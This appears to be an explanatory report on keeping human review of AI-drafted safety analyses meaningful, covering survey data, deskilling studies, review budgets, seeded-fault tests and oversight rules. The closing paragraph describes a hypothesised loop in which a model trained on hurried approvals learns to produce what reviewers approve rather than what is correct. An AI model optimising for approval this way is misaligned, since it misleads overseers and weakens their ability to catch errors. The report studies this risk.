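In many workplaces, it seems unclear who is responsible for an AI system's mistakes. In September 2026, TRADESAFE, which sells safety equipment, surveyed 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. Only 18% said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety content (*Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2026).

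Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) gives the fullest account. Of the 399 respondents who could see how their workplace produced safety documents, 51% said that it used generative AI to help write them. People in different jobs disagreed about whether anyone checked the results:

| Role | Share reporting independent review of AI-drafted documents |
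|---|---|
| Company leaders | 74% |
| Supervisors and managers | 52% |
| Frontline workers | 36% |
| Safety professionals | 23% |

Thirty-six percent of the workers said they had seen an AI-generated safety document with a fault such as an outdated requirement, a vague instruction or a missing step. One in five said they had seen a bad outcome linked to such a fault. Near misses were the most common (11%), and 3% reported a serious injury.

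These figures call for caution because TRADESAFE has a commercial interest in concern about workplace safety, and nobody checked whether the AI's errors caused the injuries. Several workers could also have reported the same accident. The survey covered documents such as lockout procedures, which tell workers how to isolate a machine from its power supply, rather than design analyses.

The low figure for safety professionals is especially hard to interpret. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) says that 77% of them "do not report" independent review, but this could include people who didn't know whether it took place, or who checked the documents themselves and did not count that as independent. Still, the gap between leaders and safety professionals is large, so an executive who believes that specialists check every AI draft should ask them whether they do.

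In a randomised scenario in the same survey, respondents read about a faulty procedure written by a person, drafted by AI and reviewed by someone, or drafted by AI without review. If the unreviewed draft led to a serious injury, 56% blamed company leadership or the safety department, compared with 39% for the reviewed draft. Only 9% blamed the employee who handled the unreviewed document. So a leader who skips the review to save time probably could not avoid blame by saying the AI made the mistake.

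### Practising without the AI

Naming a responsible engineer helps only if the engineer can still do the work. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out suspicious growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

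A fall of this size would matter to patients, but the study was not a randomised trial of exposure to AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections. The patients examined before and after the exposure differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

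A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
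|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more while they had the AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for finding a polyp after AI use compared with before had a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. An odds ratio of 0.76 would lower a detection rate of 28.3% to about 23%, a fall almost as large as the Polish one. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The two studies don't settle whether months of AI use make experts worse at working alone.

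There is somewhat stronger evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 mostly junior software engineers used a programming library called Trio. Those with AI help scored 17 percentage points lower on a comprehension quiz straight afterwards. They also finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance. Four who handed most of the work to the AI averaged below 40% on the quiz, while five who asked it follow-up questions and requested explanations averaged above 65%. Groups this small are weak evidence alone, but *Brainrot* (2026), which attributes the trial to Shen and Tamkin, also reports that passive use was worst for learning.

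Two larger or more controlled comparisons point in the same direction:

- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. Easier access to the AI led people to use it more.
- *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. A pattern in their practice records that the researchers associate with AI use went with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests that ban AI.

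Neither result shows on its own that the AI caused the weaker skill, because people who were already struggling may have been more likely to ask for help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also cautions that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. It notes that organisations can easily see what people produce with AI but seldom measure what they could do without it.

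The evidence justifies protecting an engineering panel's junior staff from over-reliance first. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) reports that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI. This reduces output in the short term, because a beginner is slower or less accurate than the AI, but the company may later need that person to recognise the AI's mistakes.

Every few months, experienced engineers could analyse one section of a plant from the drawings alone, without AI, and then compare their table with the AI's. Nobody has shown how much practice is enough, but the exercise is still useful as a test because it shows what each found that the other missed. Stein points out that it requires the organisation to keep the original data, conventional software and manual procedures available.

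Reviewers need some skill in using the AI as well. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for how well users understand a system. Stein compares this understanding to knowing the limits of a safety-analysis program. An engineer who knows that the tool reads piping diagrams well and electrical drawings poorly can decide where to look first.

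### Time to check and a record of disagreement

Approving every AI decision tends to become rubber-stamping when there are too many of them, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns. The remedy is to plan the checking hours before anyone counts the savings. Suppose a HAZOP worksheet of 200 rows would take a team 200 person-hours to write, and an AI system drafts it in 20 minutes. A proper review might need:

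- 60 hours for the 30 most severe rows, at two hours each
- 42.5 hours for the other 170 rows, at 15 minutes each
- 40 hours to search the drawings for hazards that the draft omits.

The total is 142.5 hours, so the AI saves about 58 hours instead of nearly all 200. If a manager allows only 50 hours, reviewers have an average of 15 minutes a row and no time to look for missing hazards. They will probably still sign the worksheet, because the deadline leaves them little choice.

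*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, goes further. It argues that an organisation cannot get the full productivity gain from automating analysis and also keep meaningful human oversight of it, because oversight takes up the time and expertise that the AI was supposed to free. This is too pessimistic for findings that are quick to check, such as a fault marked on a drawing. It applies better to hazards the AI has missed, because checking for them properly means redoing much of the analysis.

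Giving reviewers time to check the AI's work won't help if they expect to be penalised for using it. Stein warns that a formal duty to check will likewise fail if managers penalise people who cause delay. He recommends that reviewers record their doubts, the alternatives they considered, and when they disagreed with the AI. The argument for recording dissent rests mainly on past accidents. Allan McDonald's objection to the Challenger launch never reached the senior managers who could have stopped it, and a written objection would have helped only if it had reached them.

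A dissent record should name the person who must answer it and go to whoever makes the final decision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long had formal procedures for staff who disagree with a proposed decision, and a company could adopt similar procedures for disagreements with AI findings. For example, an engineer who thinks the AI is wrong to accept the reactor's alarm could record the reason, and the chair could not close the item without a written reply.

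The record can easily become a formality. If the form requires one doubt for every review, reviewers will write harmless ones. An auditor can learn more by checking whether anyone answered the objections, how often the objections changed the analysis, and what happened to the careers of the people who raised them.

### Acceptance rates and checking records

An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers still check the AI's findings may start by counting how many they accept. This number is easy to collect and easy to misread. The acceptance rate is

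(1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) + *p* × *m*,

where *p* is the share of AI findings that are wrong, *f* is the share of correct findings that the reviewer rejects, and *m* is the share of wrong findings that the reviewer accepts. Very different reviewers can have the same rate:

| Reviewer | AI findings that are wrong | Correct findings rejected | Wrong findings accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
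| Careful | 10% | 5% | 20% | 87.5% |
| Rejects one in eight at random | 10% | 12.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Careful, with a better AI | 1% | 5% | 20% | 94.3% |

The careful reviewer catches four in five of the wrong findings, while the one who rejects at random catches only one in eight. The careful reviewer's acceptance rate also rises when the AI improves, even though the quality of the checking hasn't changed. The acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't show whether reviewers are careful or too trusting.

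The rate at which reviewers change the AI's text has the same weakness, and many changes only correct style. Counting changes to causes, safeguards or severity ratings is more useful. Stein suggests watching for a fall in the rate of changes, which may be an early sign of automation bias. A fall may equally mean that the AI has improved, so the organisation needs another measure to tell which.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest checking whether review time falls while approval rates stay the same, whether reviewers spend longer on more complex work, and whether they ask for more evidence when the stakes rise. In a HAZOP, the software could record how often a reviewer opened the instrument diagram before accepting an alarm as a safeguard. The reviewer should also write down what the diagram shows, because the Berlin process-plant experiments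 showed that people can open every reading and still not take it in.

Mitchell and her co-authors acknowledge that monitoring reviewers in this way is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to appraise staff. People who know that opened drawings count in their favour will open more drawings, whether or not they read them. One compromise is to show each reviewer their own results privately and give managers only the team's. Reviewers would still get individual feedback, and in Cymek's monitoring experiments people stopped relaxing when they expected it.

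### Testing reviewers with seeded faults

Seeded faults measure detection directly, because somebody knows the right answers. The size of the test follows from the same formula as Tan's acceptance thresholds. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers miss fewer than 10% of such faults, an organisation needs them to catch 29 in a row, because 0.9^28 ≈ 0.052 is just above 5% and 0.9^29 ≈ 0.047 is below it. This assumes that each fault is an independent test. A larger test can allow for some misses:

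| Misses allowed | Seeded faults needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |

The organisation has to choose the size of the test beforehand. If it plans for 29, sees one miss and then extends the test to 46, it gives poor reviewers a second chance to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%.

Good reviewers can fail this test. A team that misses only 5% of seeded faults has a 0.95^29 ≈ 23% chance of catching 29 in a row, so it will fail about three times in four. The organisation should therefore report the result as a range of plausible miss rates rather than a plain "pass" or "fail".

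The choice of faults matters at least as much as the number. Catching 29 invented equipment tags is no evidence that reviewers would notice a missing power-cut hazard. A test needs rows with wrong details, rows with wrong reasoning, and real hazards deleted from the draft. For 95% confidence on each type separately, the organisation would need to seed at least 29 faults of each type, or 87 in total.

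Putting 29 faults into one 200-row worksheet would make about one row in seven wrong. Reviewers would soon notice and check more carefully than usual. Two faults per worksheet would be more realistic, but the test would take 15 worksheets. A team that reviews one a month would need more than a year, during which the AI model might well change. Several teams could pool their results to finish sooner, though the pooled figure could hide one team's poor result.

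Small tests are also poor at detecting gradual decline. An organisation needs about 200 seeded faults in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%. Few engineering teams could manage this, so most will also have to watch for early signs of decline in how long reviews take, whether reviewers open the drawings and whether they make substantive changes.

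Seeded faults can also help estimate how many real faults remain. If reviewers catch 24 of 30 seeded faults (80%) and also find 12 real ones, the estimated number of real faults is 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15, which leaves three undiscovered. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as seeded ones. They are probably harder to find, because seeded faults are limited to those that someone could think of, so three is more likely to be too low than too high.

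Testing reviewers with seeded faults must not create a hazard of its own. Someone outside the panel should keep a list of the faults and remove every one before anybody uses the document. Reviewers should know that such tests take place, but not when. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed fault could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. Managers who want reviewers to cooperate should prefer these responses to punishment.

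### Rules for AI in products and AI in reviews

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known legal duty on human oversight, requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Mitchell and colleagues summarise it as requiring that the people overseeing a system be able to spot anomalies, interpret the output, override it, and stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

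The Act originally scheduled these duties to apply from August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and from August 2027 to AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. A company planning around these dates should check the version of the Act in force.

High-risk systems include AI that is a safety component in certain products or in critical infrastructure. An AI controller that shuts a valve to prevent an accident could well qualify. An AI system that only drafts the HAZOP table for that valve probably doesn't, because it performs no safety function in the plant. A lawyer would have to check the particular use. Article 14 might therefore not apply even if the plant depended on an analysis that reviewers had approved without reading. The owner would still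 have the ordinary duty to produce a sound analysis, even if an AI wrote it.

US nuclear guidance has a similar gap. NRC staff use NUREG-0711 to review the human-factors engineering of plants. Under this guidance, applicants should justify what they automate, assess the monitoring that this leaves to people, and show that operators can take over if the automation fails. NUREG-0700 covers the design of displays and controls. Stein points out that these documents help the NRC judge other organisations' automation, but do not guide its use of AI in its own reviews. The NRC's AI strategic plan, NUREG-2261, covers the agency itself and includes workforce training, but does not set requirements for each review.

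The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published non-binding guidance, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, in 2025. According to Stein, it covers human factors, the need for AI systems to explain their output, and a graded approach that treats riskier uses more strictly. The graded approach would suit a review panel, which could demand much more evidence for an AI finding about a bursting vessel than for one about a drip tray.

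The European Union Aviation Safety Agency classifies machine-learning applications by how much they do, from assisting a person to acting largely alone. Its guidance is mainly for AI used in aircraft and air operations, so it is more useful for a cockpit assistant than for a tool that reads the cockpit's safety case. The draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers AI in or around the functions that keep equipment safe, known as functional safety. The 2024 technical report that preceded it, ISO/IEC TR 5469, also considers the use of AI to design safety functions, which is closer to what a drafting tool does. Neither ISO/IEC document sets out how a panel should check an AI finding.

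A company can use the questions in NUREG-0711 to assess its own review tool on its own initiative. For the reactor's HAZOP, it would write down what the AI does, such as comparing equipment tags, and what engineers must decide, such as whether an alarm counts as a safeguard. It would then estimate how much checking the engineers would still have to do, and confirm that the team could finish the study if the tool were unavailable.

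### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that human oversight can survive in its present form, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. They add that people who supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, must approve a stream of requests and soon stop paying close attention. Each approval takes judgement, but routine approval gives people little chance to practise it.

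Their paper is an argument about AI agents in general, not a study of engineering panels. Some of its evidence is programmers' own accounts and early laboratory results, and the colonoscopy studies show that the claim about lost skill is unsettled. They discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This reply is weaker for review panels, because a HAZOP draft is more like a returned document in that the panel can take time to judge it.

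Another objection is that better AI will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that faultless agents are unrealistic and that current rules still require human oversight. But a tool can become safer overall even while its reviewers get worse. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of rows and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so errors remain in 2% of rows. If a new model is wrong on only 1% of rows and its reviewers relax and catch only 20% of the errors, errors remain in 0.8%. If the new model is wrong on 3% of rows, the same relaxed reviewers leave errors in 2.4%, more than before. Weaker reviewing is therefore a concern when it declines faster than the AI improves, or when the remaining errors are the most dangerous ones.

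In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all interviewees agreed that people currently approve the AI's work, and many expected a shift towards supervising it from a distance. One, from the energy industry, wanted to build confidence first and then "incrementally release the human". This could be sensible if the confidence comes from independent audits of the AI's errors, but not if it comes from a long run of unchecked approvals.

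Such approvals could also make the AI harder to oversee. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve smooth, confident summaries and a developer trains the next model on those approvals. The model then learns to write what people approve quickly, which may differ from what is correct. They present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened to a review tool. A company can still guard against it cheaply with a contract that bars the supplier from treating an engineer's approval as proof that a finding was right.
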